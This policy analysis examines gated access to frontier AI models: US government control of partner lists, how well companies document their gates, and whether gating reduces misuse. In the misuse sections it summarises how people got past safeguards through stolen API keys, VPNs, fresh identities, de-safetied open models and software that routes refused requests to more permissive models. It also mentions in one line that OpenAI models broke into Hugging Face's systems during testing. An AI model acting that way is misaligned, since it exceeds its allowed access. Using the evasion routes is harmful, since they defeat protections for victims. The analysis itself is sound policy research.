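*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report of 17 July, cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed CNBC's report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners. According to CNBC's source, Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of that approval.

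A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Read narrowly, the denial doesn't contradict the report, since officials could let the company decide whether to release a model and still decide which partners get it first. The June order provided for joint selection of partners, and officials had already used such lists, as the events of 26 June show. The claim that approval had become a standing requirement is less certain because it depends on unnamed sources.

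Kessler gave the clearest public account of what would happen to a company that declined to cooperate. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next AI company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The review was voluntary, but companies had just seen Anthropic lose two models for more than two weeks.

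Some of the doubts came from Trump's own side. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, accepted in June that there was "some truth" in Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. Sacks responded, "This is how you lose the AI race," arguing that other countries would not follow American rules.

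### The framework the public can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework at about the 60-day deadline and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

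The vetting plan exempts open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). These are the models for which a check before release matters most, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards, as Meta found with LLaMA. But Chinese developers, who make some of the most popular open models, would have no reason to submit theirs to the NSA, so reviewing open models would mainly have slowed American developers.

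Trump's order requires the NSA's tests to be classified. There is a good reason for this, since publishing them could reveal to other governments which hacking abilities the United States can recognize. The order doesn't require the rest of the framework to be classified, such as how long a review takes or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The main objection was that large companies had read the rules while smaller ones had to guess. Open-source developers had also largely missed the preview. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

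Would-be partners were no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". By then, "trusted partner" had referred to Anthropic's Glasswing members, the organizations in Lutnick's annex, OpenAI's 20 or so customers and whoever the new framework would admit. A company on one of these lists couldn't assume it was on another. Trump's order had also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate, but these organizations are among the least able to send someone to Washington to ask how to get it.

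### What allied countries lost

The June shutdown gave America's allies a specific reason to worry. Anthropic had just extended Mythos to organizations in more than 15 countries, and those organizations lost the new model overnight along with everyone else. US organizations got it back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

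*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that such episodes will push other countries to build their own models or adopt open ones, many of them Chinese. It cites a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK that had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British model. The directive made a theoretical risk real, but it can explain only part of these efforts because countries had been pursuing AI independence well before June.

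RUSI accepts that governments may need early access to powerful models. The EU can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, but under a published law. The US threshold is classified, so an ally can't tell in advance which models it might have to wait for. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

By late September, the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them, "because they’re American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The institute had tested Mythos Preview in April and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If the companies comply without delaying their launches, the institute will have less time to find problems before a release.

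By December 2026, the government also had a role in the companies' permanent programs. Anthropic was working with US officials to review applications for the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program, and it had also developed its program for life scientists with the government.

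## How well was each step documented?

By 2026, AI companies explained how to get gated access in more detail than they had in 2020, but they usually published less about what happened afterwards. The US government published very little about either for its trusted partners.

The table compares nine gates on six questions. "Numbers" means the numbers of applicants, admissions and refusals. "None known" means the operator does not appear to have publicly described a way to appeal.

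| Gate | Announced at the start? | Admission criteria public? | Reasons given? | Numbers published? | Appeal? | Later report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Research partners only | None known | Yes |
| GPT-3 beta (2020) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Applicants and users, roughly | None known | Yes |
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Yes | No | Yes | Admissions only | None known | Early on |
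| LLaMA (2023) | Yes | Partly | Briefly | Requests only | None known | No |
| Verified Organization (2025) | On a support page | Partly | Yes, later removed | No | In some cases | No |
| Claude's ID checks (2026) | On a help page | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program (2026) | Yes | Glasswing no, CVP yes | Yes | Glasswing admissions only | Removed from the help page | Glasswing yes, CVP no |
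| Trusted Access and Daybreak (2026) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Admissions only | No, but some retries | Partly |
| Government's trusted partners (2026) | Partly | No | Partly | No | None known | No |

None of the operators published how many applicants it had refused. OpenAI came closest when a spokesperson said it had approved the "overwhelming majority" of GPT-3 apps. Without refusal counts, the other figures are hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI reports that Daybreak has thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, but those 2,000 could be nearly all the applicants or a small fraction of them.

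### Entries that are open to dispute

Several gates are marked "partly" because the operator published only some of its criteria. OpenAI explained what it considered before releasing each larger GPT-2 model, but not how it chose its four research partners. Its rules for GPT-3 products were much clearer than its rules for admitting people from the waitlist. DALL·E 2 is marked "no" because OpenAI called its early outside users "trusted" without saying what qualified them.

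Verified Organization is the hardest gate to classify on the first question. OpenAI first published the requirement on a support page, apparently without a launch post. Singh, citing that page, wrote that OpenAI was still "considering" the check, which took effect the same month. A developer mocked the quiet start in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. Answering "no" would be unfair because the rule was public from the start, but customers had to find it themselves.

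Anthropic says its ID checks for Claude are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law, but it doesn't specify which uses lead to a check. Forrester noted this omission when Anthropic introduced the checks, and Anthropic had not corrected it by November.

Anthropic described most members of Project Glasswing as organizations that build or maintain critical software, but an outsider can't tell from that description whether they would qualify. Open-source maintainers were an exception, since they could apply through a separate program.

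Anthropic also promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days and published one after 45. It released a ledger of disclosed flaws on the same day, but Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic then did not update it for about three months. Glasswing still earns a "yes" for its later report. However, the published figures covered software flaws, so they are better evidence of the value of giving defenders access than of whether the gate kept other people out.

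Daybreak has a "partly" in the last column for a similar reason. OpenAI has described useful work by members, including US water utilities that reviewed their code and fixed flaws after a series of attacks, but it does not appear to have reported how many members misused their access. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but that, combined with its safeguards, they "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm". Outsiders would need figures on misuse to check the second claim.

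The government announced part of its process in Trump's June order, which provided for trusted partners. But the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through a private letter, and the letter's reasons became public mainly because Reuters obtained a copy.

### How the help pages changed

Companies now put many of their access rules on help pages, which they can rewrite at any time. In April 2026 people applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program through *Cyber Use Case*, a form with a few lines of introduction. By December the program's help page was about six times as long as in July. Saved copies from three dates show what Anthropic added and removed.

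| Date of copy (2026) | What applicants had to show | What refused applicants were told | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 July | A legitimate defensive purpose | They could file an appeal | Two business days |
| 24 October | Their identity, their security work and the security controls for their tier | Five factors that might explain a refusal | Seven business days |
| 2 December | The same, plus specific evidence for each kind of red team | They could reapply after seven days | Two days to two weeks, with no target for the top tier |

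In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* included an appeal form and said the company expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". By October, Anthropic had removed both the form and that sentence. It may still hear appeals some other way, but a refused applicant would no longer learn about appeals from this page.

Reapplying helps an applicant who forgot a certificate, but it is a poor substitute for an appeal, in which someone reviews a decision that may have been wrong. By December, Anthropic had also dropped the October list of factors. A company that was refused because it mainly serves military customers, for example, would now find detailed advice on improving its evidence but little indication that it was refused for another reason.

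OpenAI, by contrast, slightly relaxed its rules for Daybreak. In August it allowed no retries or appeals, but by late November it permitted another attempt if the verification process offered one. Support staff still could not override a decision.

Two forum threads show how the August rule affected people. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant who had passed the outside contractor's ID check was told that OpenAI could neither change the result nor give a reason. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes a user who lost access through OpenAI's own technical fault after more than a month as a Daybreak Blue member. OpenAI asked this user to verify again, and the new check returned a "definitive eligibility result" of ineligible. These are the users' own accounts, and OpenAI may have had good grounds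 for both refusals, but without an appeal neither user could find out whether it did.

By August 2026, OpenAI's page on Verified Organization included a new list of common reasons for a failed check, such as a blurry ID or a name that didn't match official records. Another listed reason was that the organization "does not meet current eligibility requirements", but the page did not define those requirements. OpenAI had also removed its 2025 explanation about reducing unsafe use of AI, so new customers could not learn from the page why OpenAI had introduced the check.

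Anthropic's page on ID checks also lost some detail. In May, it listed four reasons Anthropic might ban someone after verification. By November, it referred to "a variety of reasons" and gave only one example, repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms. The page still linked to the appeal form.

OpenAI's help pages show how long ago the company last updated them, but not what it changed. Its usage policies have a dated changelog, and a similar one for access rules would take little effort. Without one, outsiders have to compare saved copies of the pages and can only date a change to the period between two copies.

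### Did documentation get worse after 2019?

The table could be read as showing a steady decline in documentation since GPT-2. OpenAI published three updates on GPT-2 in nine months but does not appear to have published any results for Verified Organization in about 20 months.

But starting the comparison with GPT-2 favors the early period. OpenAI needed to explain that release because it was trying to persuade other researchers to change how they published, and it had only four research partners to describe. The early gates were also worse documented in some respects. A developer on the GPT-3 waitlist in 2020 could learn little about how OpenAI would choose, while a penetration tester applying to Anthropic in December 2026 could read exactly which certificates would help.

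Companies generally reported less about results over time. OpenAI published a violation rate for DALL·E 2 after six weeks but no later rate, even as it admitted a million more people. Meta did not publicly explain how it chose LLaMA's users, even after two senators asked. Anthropic's Glasswing report is an exception, with far more data than anything OpenAI published about GPT-3.

Commercial incentives may explain part of this pattern. Clear entry rules save a company work, because fewer applicants send the wrong documents or contact support. A report on misuse mostly helps outsiders, and it can embarrass the company. This explanation is an inference from who benefits, and no company has given it as a reason.

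The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Information about how people use the models and the effects of that use was among the hardest to find.

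Some of that fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions and raised the standard for several others. It also scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and both got 14. Scores also fell for companies that were in both editions, by 5 points for Anthropic, 14 for OpenAI and 29 for Meta, but these companies faced the harder questions too. The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share, which a stricter test can't explain.

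The index also supports the general pattern that companies documented their rules better than the results. By 2024, several companies had explained how their usage policies worked and how they enforced them, but data on actual use was still scarce a year later. The 2025 edition came out before Glasswing or Trusted Access for Cyber existed, and it did not score individual gates, so it can't confirm any entry in the table.

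Just finding out what companies have disclosed takes a lot of work. Wan and colleagues spent a year on the 2025 edition and had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, now tracks whether 13 companies share usage data and report incidents and policy violations. Two people reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for that work, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

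Outside evaluators fill only part of the gap. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders test a model before release, and that companies often described their own tests too vaguely for anyone to repeat them. Even a thorough test of a model does not measure how well a company screens applicants. Britain's AI Security Institute could try to break Fable 5's safeguards, for example, without learning how many unsuitable applicants Anthropic had approved for a less restricted model. To learn that, an evaluator would need a sample of applications, the decisions on them and the later misuse cases. No outside test of the models behind these gates appears to have included this information.

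### Does secrecy keep attackers out?

Companies have a serious reason to keep some of this information private, because an impostor who knows the admission criteria knows what to fake. This reason is much stronger for the signals a company uses to detect fraud than for the documents it asks for. If OpenAI explained exactly what triggers an "integrity flag", an attacker could avoid triggering one. An attacker who reads Anthropic's requirements for small testing firms, however, still has to keep a business registered for a year and find two certified testers.

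Security is also a reason not to name all of Glasswing's members. A public list of everyone with access to Mythos would show thieves which accounts to target, and outsiders had already reached Mythos Preview through a contractor. But publishing the number of applicants and refusals would reveal almost nothing about how to get in, except perhaps in a program so small that people could guess who had applied. Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it receives and grants, so it evidently considers such totals safe.

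Secrecy is an even weaker reason for not announcing a gate or explaining its purpose. Attackers learn about an ID check when they encounter it, and telling them it is meant to reduce misuse doesn't help them.

An attacker could use repeated appeals to work out what a company is checking. To reduce this risk, the company can limit the number of appeals and have someone review the case without telling the applicant which check failed. Anthropic already lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which allows more probing than a single confidential appeal would.

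Reports on results have to leave out some details, but often only for a while, as in Anthropic's reporting on unpatched flaws. A company could report how many approved accounts it had closed for misuse without describing how it caught them, much as OpenAI did in rough terms for GPT-3 in 2022.

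## Did gating measurably reduce misuse?

Nobody appears to have measured whether gating reduces misuse, including in studies of trusted access published by early December 2026. AI companies publish cases they have caught, but not rates of misuse with and without a gate. The existing evidence is indirect. Some of it suggests that restrictions slow people down or leave them with weaker models. Much of it concerns people who bypassed the gate by using somebody else's account.

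### What a good answer would need

To measure a gate's effect, a researcher would need to know how much harm people did with the gate in place, how much they would have done without it, and how much harm moved elsewhere because of it.

The number of accounts a company closes is a poor measure of harm. One account may belong to a teenager testing the filters and another to a gang that has robbed hundreds of companies. A single operator can also hold thousands of accounts, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude. A measure of harm should also exclude incidents that no customer caused, because customer checks are irrelevant to them. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during one of OpenAI's own tests.

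Displacement can halve the benefit of a check that looks effective. Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a model and 100 of them intend to misuse it. A check stops 80 of the 100 and wrongly refuses 5% of the other 99,900 applicants, or 4,995 people. The company sees misuse fall by 80% on its own service. But if half of the 80 succeed with another account or another model, those 40 people and the 20 the check missed still misuse a model, so total misuse falls by only 40%.

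The same calculation works for any gate. Let s be the share of malicious users the gate stops, d the share of the stopped users who carry on elsewhere, and q the harm they do there as a fraction of what they would have done with the original model. Misuse then falls by s × (1 − d × q). In the example, s is 0.8, d is 0.5 and q is 1, so misuse falls by 40%. If the alternative is half as useful to an attacker, q is 0.5 and misuse falls by 60%. A company can learn something about s from its own records, but d and q depend mostly on what happens on other companies' services and on private computers.

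A large number of refusals is also weak evidence that a check works. In this example, the company refused 5,075 people, and only 80 of them (1.6%) were malicious.

Reported misuse can rise even while actual misuse falls. Suppose a company introduces a check and misuse drops from 100 cases one year to 60 the next. Over the same period, the company gets better at finding misuse and catches 50% of cases instead of 20%. It would report 20 cases in the first year and 30 in the second, and a reader of its reports would wrongly conclude that misuse had increased.

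This problem is hard to avoid because companies often add restrictions and improve detection together. For example, Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule at the same time as Fable 5's safeguards.

### What the companies caught

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten operations, including job scams and covert political posting, four of which OpenAI judged to be probably Chinese. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes cases of romance scams and another covert influence campaign from China. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, also probably Chinese, that OpenAI had banned.

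One of those groups used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons against US technology policy and tariffs. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the group connected through VPNs, which can hide a person's location. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so they had got past a location-based gate. The case can't show whether an ID check would have stopped them, because most people can open a ChatGPT account without one.

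Sometimes investigators can't tell which company's model an attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first case in which Google believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google inferred this from the code's textbook-like explanations and invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and did not name another. Unless investigators know which model an attacker used, they can't tell whether the attacker passed a gate, avoided one or used a model that had none.

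Even a large sample of banned accounts doesn't measure how common misuse is. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI more in the later and more complex stages of their operations. That finding is useful to defenders, but Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to study them. It had banned many others, so the 832 accounts are not a full count and can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse.

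The most detailed report so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. It covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, influence operations and biology. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Differences between reports may therefore reflect which cases Anthropic picked rather than a change in misuse.

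The best news for supporters of gating is that, apart from one distillation case, all the misuse Anthropic found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or the restricted Mythos models. Anthropic had also not seen anyone try to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

Fable's nearly clean record is weak evidence about gates, because anyone could sign up for Fable. It is better evidence for Fable's strict safeguards, though it covers only about two months of public use. The record of the Mythos models is more relevant because Anthropic chose the organizations that used them, but there were only about 200. Even if Anthropic would have noticed every case, a 1.5% chance of misuse at each organization would still produce no cases about one time in 20 (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The absence of cases therefore rules out frequent misuse by these organizations, but not occasional misuse.

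Counting cases may never show whether gating reduces the worst harms, because the number of biological attacks planned with Claude will hopefully stay at zero with or without a gate.

Anthropic's report documents a Russian-speaking criminal operation that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. However, the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April got in through a contractor, and two cases can't establish how often such attempts work. The Russian-speaking operation also went on using models already on sale to attack companies, so keeping it away from the unreleased model limited its tools but did not stop its crimes.

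Identity verification is only a small part of what Anthropic described. The company can ask for it when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It did not report how many accounts it had asked to verify, how many failed, or whether any operation ended as a result. A failed check is also ambiguous, because the user could be a criminal with no passport photo to send or an honest person who doesn't want to send one to a contractor.

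None of these companies appears to have compared misuse by verified and unverified users. Such a comparison would address the question directly, though imperfectly, because people who agree to show ID probably differ from those who refuse.

### Stolen and resold access

Microsoft's lawsuit over Azure OpenAI shows how people can misuse a gated service without lying to get approved. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes Azure OpenAI as a Limited Access service, open only to customers who met Microsoft's criteria. The defendants used API keys and other credentials stolen from legitimate customers to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

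The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, was organized like a small software business. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes developers who wrote the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access at several levels of service, and users who made the images. Most users would not have needed to apply to Microsoft or know how to steal a key.

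Theft also defeats the traceability that identity checks are supposed to provide, because the company's records point to the customer whose key was stolen. Microsoft had to identify the people behind Storm-2139 through its own investigation and evidence it obtained in the lawsuit. It eventually named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Counting every stolen login as a case of harm, however, would have overstated the damage. Of the seven end users described in the complaint, four had made harmful images, while the other three had got into Microsoft's systems but apparently made nothing its rules prohibited.

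Microsoft sued in December 2024 and got a court order that let it seize a website the group depended on. Members started blaming one another, and some posted personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft regards this reaction as evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The reaction is good evidence that the seizure frightened and disrupted the group, but weaker evidence that abuse fell overall, because Microsoft did not publish the number of harmful images before and after the seizure. Some of the defendants' tools also worked with other companies' AI services, so the group could have switched to those.

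By 2026, criminals were using stolen AI access for much more than images. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who spent a month attacking European political parties, news outlets and think tanks using only stolen API keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic emphasizes that the thieves took these keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems, which matters for blame but not for how well customer vetting works.

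Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires weekly key changes, which address this problem more directly than its ID checks do because a thief relying on one such key would lose access within a week. But this rule protects only program members, and thieves can take keys from any customer. The French-speaking activist also had software that switched between several keys.

Other attackers open many accounts of their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group found groups using software to sign up automatically, combine many accounts behind one connection, and replace accounts as companies banned them. Some of these groups had links to the Chinese state and were spying on governments. An ID check for every account should make this more expensive. But the Russian-speaking operation that wanted the unreleased Claude model had also found ways past identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces,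 and kept a stock of verified accounts for later use.

Resale prices are an unreliable measure of how well a gate works. A stronger gate should raise the price of resold access, but resellers often advertise discounts, which they can afford when they pay with stolen keys or cards. Prices can also mislead because the access may be fake. Anthropic found a group selling cheap "Claude" access that sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude logins. Counting that group's sales would overestimate the misuse of Claude.

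One of the few published figures on the effect of action against fraudulent accounts comes from outside AI. In 2023, Microsoft seized the infrastructure of a Vietnamese operation that had created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts for sale to criminals. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that the seizure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. Microsoft doesn't say how long the reduction lasted, and it measured sign-ups rather than the fraud and spam that followed. The reduction also came from shutting down a supplier, not from checking each customer's ID.

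### Where did blocked users go?

Some people have switched to new accounts or other models after Anthropic blocked them. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter stopped a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't sell Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and soon used new subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform's software so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

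The platform's users therefore moved to new accounts and to other models at the same time. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so the case is evidence of how people respond to restrictions, not of a foiled attack.

In a second biology case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher spent weeks using two of its weakest models instead. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis. If that is right, q in the formula was well below 1. But Anthropic was judging how harmless its own models were. The restriction that worked was also a filter, and the rule against using Claude from that country had already failed.

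Companies that distill models also look for the easiest target. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and one from an American rival because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

Many attackers already use several models, so they barely have to change what they do when they lose access to one. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described Chinese operators who had apparently used or tried to use both OpenAI's models and those of another American company. That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that an influence operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators that seemed to belong to other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious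 uses of AI* (2026) concluded that such activity is "seldom limited to one platform".

In all these cases, at least one AI company could see part of what happened. But when people switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, no company has a record of what they do with it. The best available evidence about this use comes from tests of what the models will do and the material people publish.

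In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them with open weights. The organization graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. About a third gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. The testers asked each question once and did not try to get around refusals, so a persistent user could probably have got more help.

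Two of the models were copies that outsiders had altered to remove their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. A substitute therefore exists for users blocked from a gated model. Among the unaltered models, open weights did not necessarily mean weaker refusals. Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the test.

The pilot also gives a reason to check users. When the testers changed the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research, but kept the technical content the same, the models' compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Compliance therefore depended partly on a claim that nobody had verified. On a service that could ask for credentials, a credential would be harder to fake than a stated reason.

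An attacker needs a model that is capable as well as willing to answer, and open models are still less capable in some areas. British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published its weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In July, an attacker who had to use K3 would have been at a substantial disadvantage. Removing a model's safety training can also make it less capable. But the gap may not last, and the number of steps completed doesn't directly measure harm.

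None of these tests measured how many people moved to open models because of a gate. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for operational help. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to over 70 deaths. These cases show that misuse happens, but not whether a gate turned anyone away first or whether the attacks would have failed without AI.

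Abusive images provide clearer evidence that people use open models to avoid detection. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. Offenders were making such images with open-source software on their own computers, where no company could refuse the request or report them. The Russian network CopyCop later produced political articles in much the same way.

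Not all of this was necessarily displacement, since Stable Diffusion had been available since August 2022 and many offenders may never have tried a restricted service. The images do show that people with a strong reason to hide can manage without a restricted service. An ID check on a hosted image generator would probably have little effect on them, though it could still affect people who act on impulse.

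### Grok before and after the paywall

The closest thing to a natural experiment happened in January 2026 and involved people acting on impulse. Users of the social network X could reply to a photo and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to change it, and Grok's public account would post the result. After Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, large numbers of people asked Grok to undress women and children in photos.

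Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts, according to The New York Times (2026). In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, it posted over 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. On 8 January, X limited image generation on its platform to people who paid for certain premium features, and the newspaper reported that the number of images fell significantly.

A payment requirement is a gate that can also work as a crude identity check. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* noted that subscribers had given X their personal and card details, so X could identify someone who misused the tool. The fall in images might therefore have come from the cost, the loss of anonymity, or most users not having a subscription on the day the rule changed.

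There are several reasons not to treat the fall as a measured reduction in abuse:

- The newspaper's figures cover all of Grok's images on X, including harmless ones. The number of abusive images could have fallen by more or less.
- The standalone Grok app still let people make images without paying, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. Images made there would not appear in a count of Grok's posts on X.
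- The craze might have faded anyway, and the threat of fines and bans was growing at the same time.
- X added wider restrictions soon afterwards, so later figures can't isolate the effect of the paywall.

Lawmakers and victims called the paywall "insulting" and "not effective", according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). Their criticism is compatible with the newspaper's figures, because a paywall can greatly reduce the number of images and still let a paying harasser continue, and that harasser's victim is helped little by other people having stopped.

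The surge before the paywall may be the more useful result. Anyone willing to install software had been able to make such images for more than three years, but the surge on X came only when people could do it for free by replying to a post. This suggests that many of them would not have looked for another tool. Displacement is probably well below the invented example's 50% for casual misuse like this, though it could easily be higher than that for organized crime or espionage.

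### Comparisons that companies did not make

OpenAI could have compared misuse before and after it ended the GPT-3 waitlist, its review of customers' products and the DALL·E 2 waitlist, but it published no such comparison. With GPT-2, it could watch only for public signs of misuse.

OpenAI's ID check of April 2025 would be especially hard to evaluate. OpenAI applied it mainly to models it was releasing that month, so there was no earlier period of use without the check to compare against. The exempted customers were also a poor comparison group, because OpenAI had chosen them for exemption based on existing trust.

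Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off everyone's access to a powerful model for more than two weeks. No study appears to have checked whether attacks on software became less common during that time, and the shutdown was probably too short to produce a visible effect. Attackers could keep using other models and exploiting flaws they had already found.

Research papers have mostly proposed identity checks without testing them. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that linking computing power to verified identities, stated purposes and records that outsiders can audit would deter misuse, but it doesn't measure that effect. Its reasoning is plausible and similar to what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their own programs.

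### Do bank checks offer a better record?

Banks have run a large and expensive system of identity checks for decades, under legal duties that AI companies mostly don't have, and still no one knows how much crime it prevents. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system, and probably only about 0.2%. That figure doesn't measure the full effect of the checks, because it leaves out criminals who were deterred or had to pay more to hide their money.

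Reported cases pose the same problem in banking as in the second invented example. After the Bank of Boston's penalty pushed more US banks to file the required reports, the number of reports could rise without any increase in money laundering.

The comparison with banks has limits. Criminals have a reason to keep returning to banks because stolen money is most useful when they can spend it openly, and a bank can sometimes freeze an account before the money is gone. An attacker who gets working code from an AI model, by contrast, can save it and never return. But an AI company can read a customer's request, which may reveal much more about the customer's purpose than the size of a bank transfer does.

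### What each kind of evidence can establish

More case studies would not establish a rate of misuse, because companies choose which cases to publish and don't know how many they missed.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat reports | That particular people misused a model, and often how they got access | How common misuse is, or whether a gate changed it |
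| Numbers of banned accounts | How much enforcement a company carries out | How many people were behind the accounts, or how much harm they did |
| Cases of stolen or resold access | That misuse can continue without anyone passing the gate | What share of all misuse happens this way |
| Lawsuits and seizures | That a company disrupted a particular group | Whether its members stopped or moved elsewhere |
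| Tests of open-weight models | How willing and able a substitute is | How many people switch to it because of a gate |
| Counts before and after a change | Whether visible use fell at that time | Whether the gate caused the fall, without a similar group that had no gate |
| Experience from banking | Which problems to expect from identity checks | How large the effect would be for AI |
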